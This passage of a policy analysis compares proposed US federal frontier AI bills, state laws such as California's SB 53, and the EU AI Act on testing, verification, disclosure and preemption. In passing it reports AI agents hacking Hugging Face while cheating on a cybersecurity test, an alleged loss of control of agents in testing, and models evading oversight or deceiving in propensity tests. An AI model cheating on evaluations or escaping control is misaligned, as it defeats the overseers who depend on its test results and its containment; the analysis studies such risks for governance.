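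The draft would leave the examination of models to private organisations licensed by CAISI, known as independent verification organisations. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supportive article in the Washington Examiner, compared this to an independent crash test. Verification would be compulsory for the most powerful models, and CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with help from other agencies and outside experts. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

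In return, the federal rules would displace state ones for three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said that the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

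Like the state laws, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but sorts developers partly by what they spend on AI. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. This definition would cover a well-funded company that earns too little to count as large in California. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

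The bill would require large developers to publish a framework, as in California, and hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow it, as in Illinois. The framework would also have to meet minimum federal requirements, which neither state sets. The bill would count any loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack.

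Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, including for models they use only internally. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets an unusual standard, under which safeguards are good enough if they reduce the catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model with enormous expected benefits could pass with a considerable risk of disaster, and the developer is likely to have the most optimistic estimate of the benefits.

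The verifier would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. It could demand access to systems, staff and documents, which is much more than an Illinois auditor gets. The bill mainly describes a review of the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards. A good verifier would want to test the model for that review, but the bill doesn't specifically require testing, so comparing the review to a crash test would be an overstatement.

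Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill partly counteracts this, because a verifier could lose its licence if models it assessed turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution.

#### What a bad result would trigger

A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 more, after which the Secretary would need to make a new finding to continue. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then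 challenge it in court. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day.

How often the Secretary could use this power would depend on how "imminent" is interpreted. A catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, and the bill defines an imminent one as "present or impending". On a broad reading, the Secretary could act against any model that currently poses such a chance. A company would argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless and that Congress must have meant an emergency.

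The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for frontier models, and the sponsors' summary names all three state laws as targets. State attorneys general could have opted in to receive the reports and enforce the federal rules.

### The Senate draft and the bills of late 2026

In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, the leading proposals would still let the government block models but would no longer override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

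The first is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte is not formally sponsoring. It still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses these organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the federal proposals, it is the closest to the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023.

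Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and published a full draft on 2 December. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of an unacceptably dangerous model. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

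Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, who represents Utah, also wanted to leave room for state safeguards.

| Proposal | Mandatory? | Who examines the model or its safety | What a bad result triggers | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Federal agencies | Nothing specified | Not mentioned |
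| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Yes | Department of Energy | A report | Not mentioned |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | For the most powerful models | Licensed private verifiers | An attorney general can go to court | Overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | For very large developers | Licensed private verifiers | Suspension if the risk is imminent | Overridden on frontier safety |
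| Senate draft, September | Unclear | Unclear | The government can block the model | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Yes | Private verifiers | The government can block the model | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Private verifiers | No approval, so no release | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes | Government evaluators | The government can block the model | Stronger laws survive |

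### Government testers or private ones

Government evaluators don't need a developer's business, so they have less reason to please it. They can also use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. But CAISI's budget is small. In June, Rep. Lori Trahan's office put CAISI's current appropriation at $15 million a year and proposed $100 million. METR needed roughly $400,000 of model access to investigate the Hugging Face hack. At that price, CAISI's whole appropriation would cover 37 such investigations and leave nothing for salaries.

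Private verifiers could expand faster because developers would pay them, but that payment is also the main threat to their independence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditors to report every year on how independent the verifiers are. Government evaluators seem the safer choice for a test that decides whether a company can sell its most valuable product, provided that Congress funds enough of them.

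### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

AI companies have also proposed laws. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

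The following month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

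According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that frontier rules might entrench the largest companies. The October draft also gives people some reason to suspect Anthropic's motives.

But the November outline would put real burdens on Anthropic. The power to block training and the waiting period would both affect the companies with the strongest models first. The best argument for Sacks's view is that a waiting period that binds everyone also stops rivals from overtaking the leader while it lasts. That would be a reason to examine who sets the standards and which companies they cover, but it doesn't show that outside testing is a bad idea, especially since the SAFE AI Act would go at least as far.

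### The time Congress has left

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, which may help the newer proposals, though Trump could still veto them.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin 18 months after it became law, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, developers wouldn't have to comply with most of it until September 2028, eight months after Illinois's audit duty begins.

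## The 2023 ideas compared across the laws

The table below compares the eight ideas with six legal texts. Timing, outside scrutiny and enforcement have two rows each, because the laws treat the parts of each idea differently.

| Idea from 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | EU AI Act with its Code | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who is covered: duties above a compute threshold | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
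| 2. Capability tests | Disclosed only | Required | Required | Disclosed only | Disclosed only | Disclosed only |
| 3. Propensity tests | Absent | Voluntary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 4. Timing: tests during training | Absent | Voluntary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 4. Timing: tests before internal use | Absent | Voluntary | Required | Disclosed only | Disclosed only | Disclosed only |
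| 5. Release condition | Absent | Voluntary | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 6. Outside scrutiny: external evaluation | Absent | Voluntary | Absent | Disclosed only | Disclosed only | Disclosed only |
| 6. Outside scrutiny: compliance audit | Absent | Voluntary | Required | Absent | Absent | Required |
| 7. Reporting results to government, at least in summary | Required | Voluntary | Required | Required | Required | Required |
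| 8. Enforcement: penalties | Absent | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| 8. Enforcement: licence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

"Disclosed only" means a developer must publish or report what it does, even if it does very little. "Voluntary" appears only in the EU column and marks promises that bind companies once they sign the Code.

Some entries are hard to classify. The 2023 order set no penalty of its own for failing to report. The EU Act lets officials demand test results, but only the Code requires companies to send them without being asked. The three state laws have no release condition, but a company that writes one into its framework must follow it.

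Published comparisons mostly support the three columns on the right. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes those laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 makes developers explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, which is close to what "disclosed only" means.

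Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) conflicts with the table. It describes the Illinois audits as "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds like an external evaluation, but the Illinois General Assembly required only an audit of compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* opens by calling them "safety audits of frontier AI models", but its detailed summary correctly describes them as compliance audits.

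### Revenue tests

The 2023 proposals used computation to identify models that might be dangerous. The three state laws keep this test but reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which doesn't indicate whether a model is dangerous. The 2023 order, the EU Act and SB 1047 had no revenue condition.

Suppose a laboratory funded mainly by investors earns $300 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, while an established company earns $2 billion and trains one with 1.1 × 10^26. The laboratory used about 18 times as much computation, but only the established company counts as large and has to publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. If the laboratory's revenue rose to $3 billion in 2027, it would not count as large until January 2028, because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue.

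In the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford the paperwork, but a small company can be at the frontier. The Legislature partly conceded this in another finding, where it warned that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law.

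A fixed compute threshold also differs from the May 2023 paper's definition of the frontier. Shevlane and colleagues defined it relative to the most capable existing models, so a model could stop counting as frontier as the field advanced. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the leaders. The EU has a procedure, outlined in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, for arguing that a particular model poses no systemic risk, but the state laws have no equivalent.

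### How much harm counts

| Text | Casualties | Damage | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 paper | Tens of thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Also counts severe political and social disruption |
| Executive Order 14110 | No figure | No figure | Serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety |
| EU AI Act and Code | No figure | No figure | Significant impact on the EU market |
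| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Damage counts if it comes from attacks on critical infrastructure or crimes by a model with little supervision |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident, involving one of three kinds of conduct |

Even if "tens of thousands" means 10,000, the May 2023 figure is 200 times the number in the state laws, which also count serious injuries. The lowest reading of "hundreds of billions" is at least 100 times the state laws' damage figure. The laws therefore call for developers to consider much smaller disasters than the researchers had in mind.

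A lower figure widens the range of harms a developer has to consider, but it doesn't make the laws stricter overall, because it doesn't require more tests or bring more companies under the law. The state laws also narrow the range. If a model carried out 100 unsupervised cyberattacks on different companies, each costing $20 million, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could argue that no single incident came near $1 billion. SB 1047's final text expressly counted a "series of cyberattacks", though only on critical infrastructure. New York and Illinois also exclude losses in share value, so a stock market crash wouldn't count as property damage.

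Shevlane and colleagues included harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, such as a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse or the widespread disempowerment of governments. Of the texts compared here, only the EU's clearly cover similar harms, mainly through the Code's category of harmful manipulation.

The later state laws are stricter than SB 1047 about information that people could find elsewhere. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model, so a developer could have argued that a smaller model below the threshold already gave the same advice. The later laws exclude information only if it is publicly accessible from something other than a foundation model, so a developer can't use the availability of the same information from another company's chatbot as an excuse.

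### From propensity tests to loss of control

In 2023, a propensity test was meant to find a model's bad tendencies before they did damage. The laws other than the EU Code mostly deal with the result of those tendencies, a model that escapes human control. The three state laws count evading control as a source of catastrophic risk, and a large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company.

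A developer could address that risk by testing the model's tendencies. It could also rely on monitoring and restricted access without finding out what the model would do if it had the chance. Both approaches are useful, but the state laws don't require either.

The meaning of "incident reporting" also changed. Shevlane and colleagues used the term for developers sharing worrying evaluation results with one another, with third parties or with regulators. They imagined regulators might eventually keep a list of dangerous or banned training methods and update it after a sufficiently worrying report. In the state laws, an incident is usually an event that has already hurt someone, and deception by a model in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

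The exclusion for tests makes some sense, because companies might stop looking for deception if every discovery counted as an incident. But it also means a propensity test that finds deception produces no incident report. At most, the result appears in a summary of the developer's risk assessment.

The May 2023 paper warned that detailed capability results could show competitors how good a new model was and encourage them to rush. It therefore suggested, as one option, that developers share mainly propensity results with one another and report dangerous capabilities only when a model passed a high threshold. The state laws do almost the reverse. They require developers to publish how they assess capability thresholds, but they do not mention propensity.

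### Testing during training

Only the EU Code keeps the 2023 idea of testing models regularly during training. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a testing procedure before training began, but they would have had to run the tests only before using or releasing the model.

Testing a model only at the end of a long development process has two drawbacks. The money has already been spent, and, as Shevlane and colleagues pointed out, the results may reveal little about the base model, the version that exists before safety training. A finished model may refuse to discuss pathogens even though the base model would explain them freely. If thieves take an early copy, it may be more dangerous than the model that was tested.

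### From auditing models to auditing compliance

The May 2023 paper proposed an external audit to test the model itself. It also suggested auditing the developer's decision whenever a release turned out to have been recognisably unsafe. None of the six texts includes this second kind of audit.

SB 1047 and Illinois's SB 315 both call for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this section". SB 1047's section required developers to test and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so an auditor would have had to consider whether the developer had obeyed the ban. SB 315's section has no duty to test and no such ban.

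### Licences

None of the six texts requires developers to obtain a licence. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois are the closest to a licence in form, but officials can't reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. Developers must renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York.

### A worked example: help with a biological weapon

Suppose a company earned $2 billion in 2026 and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold and 30 times the European one. The company plans to release the model in the EU, California, New York and Illinois on Monday 1 February 2027. On 11 January, its specialists find that a version without safeguards gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that the information isn't available from public sources.

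The company has already notified the European Commission of the model, published a framework and registered in New York and Illinois.

| Law | What it must do | Whom it must tell | May it release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, if it signed the Code | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level and complete the full assessment | The AI Office, in a report due at release | Only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
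| EU, if it didn't sign | Assess and mitigate the risk, and be able to defend its methods | The AI Office, if asked | Yes, after mitigation |
| California | Follow its framework and summarise the assessment and results | The public, by the time of release | Yes, unless its framework forbids it |
| New York | The same, under a more detailed framework | The public, by the time of release | Yes, unless its framework forbids it |
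| Illinois | Summarise the assessment and results in machine-readable form | The public, by the time of release | Yes, since the duty to follow a framework starts in 2028 |

The company doesn't have to tell any American official during those three weeks. Nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone, so there is no critical safety incident to report. Neither the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois nor the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger starts, because both apply only to incidents.

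If the company's staff also use the model, the company may have to include the finding in its next confidential summary on internal use. If it sent the last summary on 31 December, the next would normally be due at the end of March, eight weeks after release.

The state laws provide a confidential channel for assessments of internal use, but officials learn of findings about a model that is about to go on sale through a public summary. The company may remove details from the summary for public safety, as long as it describes what it removed. It should redact carefully because, according to the May 2023 paper, even announcing a dangerous capability could encourage someone to pursue it. Oddly, this leaves officials with the same vague summary as everyone else, even though they most need the details.

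An employee could warn the state earlier. California and Illinois protect members of the safety team who tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger. The New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026), the text behind the amended RAISE Act, contains no such protection. The company could also volunteer the model for federal testing, but the benchmarks under the June 2026 order cover only hacking.

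The EU Code would probably delay the launch. The company would need to add safeguards, such as filters on biology questions, and have people try to defeat them. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, and only 15 remain. If the company hurried, it would have to explain to the AI Office why the shorter period was adequate.

Even outside the Code, the company would break Article 55 if it released the model in the EU without any mitigation, and the maximum fine would be 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million. In California or New York, releasing the model would be a violation only if the company broke its own framework or hid what it found, and the maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million.

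Most companies would presumably add the filters anyway, and that may well be enough if customers can use the model only through the company's servers. The laws differ more if the company wants to publish the weights, since users could then remove the safeguards. A signatory of the Code would find it very hard to call that risk acceptable. The three state laws would allow publication if the company's framework did. Under SB 1047, a court could have found the risk unreasonable, in which case even the company's staff could not have used the model for ordinary work.

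### Which texts influenced which

Similar ideas can come from a common discussion, so a resemblance doesn't prove that one text influenced another. It is fair to call an influence documented if the later text or its drafters name the earlier one, or if the two share wording too unusual to be a coincidence. Shared numbers, ideas and authors make influence more likely but don't document it.

The links between the three state laws clearly meet this test. All three laws define catastrophic risk partly by crimes that include "theft by false pretense", a phrase that three legislatures are very unlikely to have chosen independently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

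Some of SB 1047's wording also reappears in later laws. Its safety protocol consisted of "documented technical and organizational protocols", and SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework with the same words. The Illinois audit report must assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", another phrase from SB 1047, though it may have reached Illinois through a later bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. The bills are similar, but this description understates how they differ, since SB 1047 would have forbidden a dangerous release, while SB 53 requires a company to publish its plans.

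SB 1047 drew on concepts from the 2023 executive order, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech noted. Both define a computing cluster as a set of machines that are "transitively connected", with the same figures for connection speed and computing capacity.

The connection to the 2023 papers is harder to document. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature credited the California expert report and the safety frameworks that companies had already adopted voluntarily. Anthropic's policy was the first of those frameworks, and in it Anthropic credited ARC Evals and Paul Christiano. The early evaluators therefore have a documented link, through Anthropic's policy, to California law and from there to the New York and Illinois laws. The May paper, which Christiano co-wrote, is not a documented part of that link.

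The other links to the papers are only similarities so far. The July 2023 paper suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations three months before the executive order used that number, but it is a round figure just above the compute used to train the largest models of the time, and officials could have chosen it themselves. The case for influence on the EU Code is stronger because two people helped write both the Code and the May paper, but nobody has shown which clauses came from their earlier work.

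The state laws also look a little like the principles-first approach that Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024, since they require companies to address certain subjects but let them choose the methods. But the laws include much more of that approach's flexibility than of the close oversight meant to go with it.

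## Why US drafters moved from testing duties to disclosure

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and New York's passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Both bills included testing duties and would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten. This fits a wider pattern that Levy (2026) describes in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, in which governors vetoed or derailed broad AI bills they thought too onerous for the industry, and lawmakers came back with narrower ones.

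An explanation has to account for both the decisions of two governors and the changes to SB 53 in the summer of 2025, when California's legislators themselves removed an audit requirement and several details about testing. The drafting record best supports two explanations: pressure from industry and a preference for gathering evidence first. The others are mostly conjecture or explain only part of the result.

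### The state of evaluation science

Perhaps tests for dangerous capabilities were too unreliable to write into law. The July 2023 paper warned about this, and both governors gave related reasons. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence, and Hochul thought the New York bill was not specific enough.

Testing was still difficult in 2026. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. When an agent steals the answers, its score is hard to interpret, although in a test of hacking skill the theft is also informative. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

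But tests were already good enough for companies to act on. ARI points out that several developers said in 2025 their models posed greater biological risks than before, a conclusion they presumably reached at least partly by testing. It also quotes the California expert report, which found that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown in the few months since its draft.

Unreliable tests are a good reason not to name particular tests in a statute, but a law can still require testing without specifying the method, as the EU's does and New York's 2025 bill did. Unreliability is a stronger argument against a release condition, because a court would have to rely on doubtful results to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The concern about immature science was probably sincere, but it doesn't explain why the final state laws lack even a basic duty to test.

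### Lobbying

The best evidence that industry influenced the drafters is the timing of their changes. Anthropic asked California's legislators to remove most of SB 1047's provisions for enforcement before harm occurs, and they did so a few weeks later. A year later, they narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. The New Republic describes SB 53 as the end of a years-long lobbying battle.

The evidence about the governors is weaker. The trade group CCIA, in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), attributes the SB 1047 veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Industry groups had raised similar objections before the veto. Newsom may have adopted their argument because they pressed him, because he found it convincing, or for both reasons.

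Campaign money may also have influenced drafters, but letters and bill analyses record companies' requests and not their campaign contributions. Nobody appears to have publicly linked a particular sum to a particular amendment.

Lobbying can't fully explain the shift to disclosure either. Companies disagreed about what they wanted. Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI opposed it. A year later, both supported the Illinois audit requirement, which other companies' trade groups asked the governor to veto. Industry also lobbied in Europe, but the duty to evaluate remained in the law there.

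Disclosure was easier for the largest developers to accept because they were already doing much of it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that SB 53 largely codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. By June 2026, OpenAI wanted a federal law that would adopt the approach of the California, New York and Illinois laws and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). That was one company's preference after the laws had passed, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI had shaped them.

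### The threat of federal preemption

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. In mid-2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, as recounted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. On 11 December 2025, President Trump tried another approach with Executive Order 14365.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one directs federal agencies to put pressure on states. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* gives the text, which contains five main measures:

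1. The Attorney General creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
3. States on that list lose access to some of the remaining federal money for broadband, as far as the law allows.
4. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
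5. The Federal Trade Commission explains when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

The order also calls for a proposed federal statute that would override conflicting state laws. The exemptions it lists include child safety and states' own use of AI, but not frontier safety.

The Justice Department announced its task force on 9 January, within the deadline (*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). But by 22 June the Commerce Department still hadn't published its list, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, so the communications commission's deadline had not started to run.

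#### The Colorado lawsuit

The task force's first case concerned a different kind of law. Colorado's act against "algorithmic discrimination" required reasonable care to prevent AI from treating people unfairly in important decisions such as hiring. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined about two weeks later. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the act was the only state AI law named in the December order. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

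The Washington Legal Foundation may be too generous in counting the case as the task force's first victory. The federal government got much of what it wanted, but apparently without a final ruling on its constitutional argument. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had decided whether to block it (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The state then repealed and replaced the act on 14 May, with a new compliance deadline of January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). In July the federal government issued a proposal against state AI laws that still singled out the repealed act (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

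No federal lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 appears to have followed, but they were possible targets. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* warned that the Commerce Department might list the California and New York laws. S&P Global reported that two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, asked the department in February to consider the RAISE Act.

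#### Whether the threat changed the laws

The December order can't have caused the change in California, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 more than a year earlier and signed SB 53 ten weeks earlier. Earlier talk of preemption might have made legislators cautious, but the lopsided Senate vote should have reassured them.

The dates fit New York better, since Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, on condition that the legislature replace most of it. Matching California would have made it harder for federal officials to complain about a patchwork of state laws. But Hochul also had reason to want one standard because it would save companies work, and her public explanation doesn't prove that the order changed her mind.

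Choosing disclosure over testing also offered state laws little protection from this administration. The order specifically tells the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It also proposes a federal standard to override state disclosure rules. Illinois still added an audit duty seven months after the order. Preemption may have affected the New York negotiations, but it remains conjecture as a general explanation for the move to disclosure.

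### Limits in the Constitution

The Constitution restricts state laws that unduly burden commerce between states, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposed SB 1047, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state AI proposals may violate this restriction, but concedes that a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed the doctrine.

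One possible reason to prefer disclosure is that requiring a company to publish a document has much less effect outside the state than forbidding a release. If New York forbade a release, a company might have to withhold the model everywhere, because it is hard to keep software out of one state. But no court appears to have decided whether a release condition for frontier models would be unconstitutional, and a state could argue that preventing mass deaths justifies a considerable burden on interstate commerce.

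The First Amendment gives states a reason to prefer testing duties to disclosure duties, because a law that makes a company publish something compels speech, while a duty to run a test mainly regulates what the company does. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that a disclosure law's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge depend largely on which of three standards a court applies.

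| Standard | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which states rarely manage to show |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

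Courts used to apply the lenient *Zauderer* standard to most factual disclosures by businesses, but recent decisions are less predictable. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report on how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. The same court blocked a law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children, because the law required companies to give opinions.

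The first major court test for AI is a challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the summaries are commercial speech because they inform people who might buy or use a model.

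But Bernal applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two standards for commercial speech, and warned that xAI might still win once the case developed further. xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group, has urged the appeals court to use a less strict standard.

SB 53's requirement for a safety framework looks easier to defend than its requirement for a summary of catastrophic risks. A framework describes a company's own policies, and the court in *X Corp.* suggested that states could require companies to disclose existing policies. A risk summary requires a company to judge how dangerous its model is. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements and to connect disclosures to products that people use. Under that advice, a state could safely ask how many hours testers spent on a model, but would have more trouble asking whether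 the model might cause a catastrophe.

A drafter worried mainly about free speech would therefore have had little reason to replace a testing duty with public risk summaries. Neither governor's main public objections were constitutional. Constitutional concerns could explain the decisions on release conditions, but the drafting record gives that explanation little support.

### A preference for gathering evidence first

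Some supporters wanted disclosure on principle, arguing that if nobody knows which rules will work, the state can first make companies explain what they do, then use what it learns to write better laws. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on these grounds and calls it a better first step than SB 1047.

The drafting record directly supports this explanation, since both SB 53's findings and Senator Wiener's announcement drew on the report by Newsom's expert group. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also attributes the 2025 bills' focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

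But legislators followed the principle only partly. In a passage ARI quotes, the same experts wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary. Legislators cut the testing details and the audit from SB 53, though both would have produced better evidence for later laws. A legislature that only wanted to learn more before acting would have had good reason to keep them.

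Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* says more bluntly that the stronger parts of SB 1047 were "politically rejected" and that SB 53 contains what was politically acceptable in California. The two explanations are fairly compatible. The expert report gave legislators a respectable reason to start with disclosure, and industry opposition helps explain why they stopped there.

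### Why Europe kept its duty

The EU's 2021 proposal followed the model of product safety law: makers of high-risk AI systems would test them before sale, and regulators could take unsafe ones off the market. When negotiators added general-purpose models, they could adapt a system that already included testing. The US state bills were new laws for frontier models, so legislators could remove the testing duty without taking apart an existing system.

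The drafts give this explanation some support, but the product safety approach didn't make the outcome inevitable. France, Germany and Italy accepted the wider Act but wanted only codes of conduct for models, so the negotiators had to choose to keep even the basic duty to test. Product rules commonly set a fixed time for testing and require a check before sale, and Article 55 does neither.

Europe's political position probably helped as well. The EU was writing one law for all its member states, so companies couldn't ask a higher government to override it, and no single governor could veto it. Negotiators also agreed more easily on a short, general duty because they left the difficult details to a later code of practice. These are inferences from how the EU makes laws, and the drafts don't show how much each factor mattered.

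### Whether disclosure is enough

The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A published framework can change when a new kind of test appears, while amending a statute might take years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports growing agreement on this approach and finds similar requirements in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

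Critics reply that disclosure lets developers assess themselves. ARI objects to the lack of verification and points out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a severe risk it discovers. The Stanford analysis rates the law against ten principles and finds at most partial alignment with each. A few principles, such as training data quality, have little to do with catastrophic risk, but the low scores for safety and accountability are harder to dismiss. Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

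Both sides of the debate can cite the lawsuit against OpenAI. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring during tests. The state could compare OpenAI's conduct with these public promises, which is how supporters expect disclosure to work.

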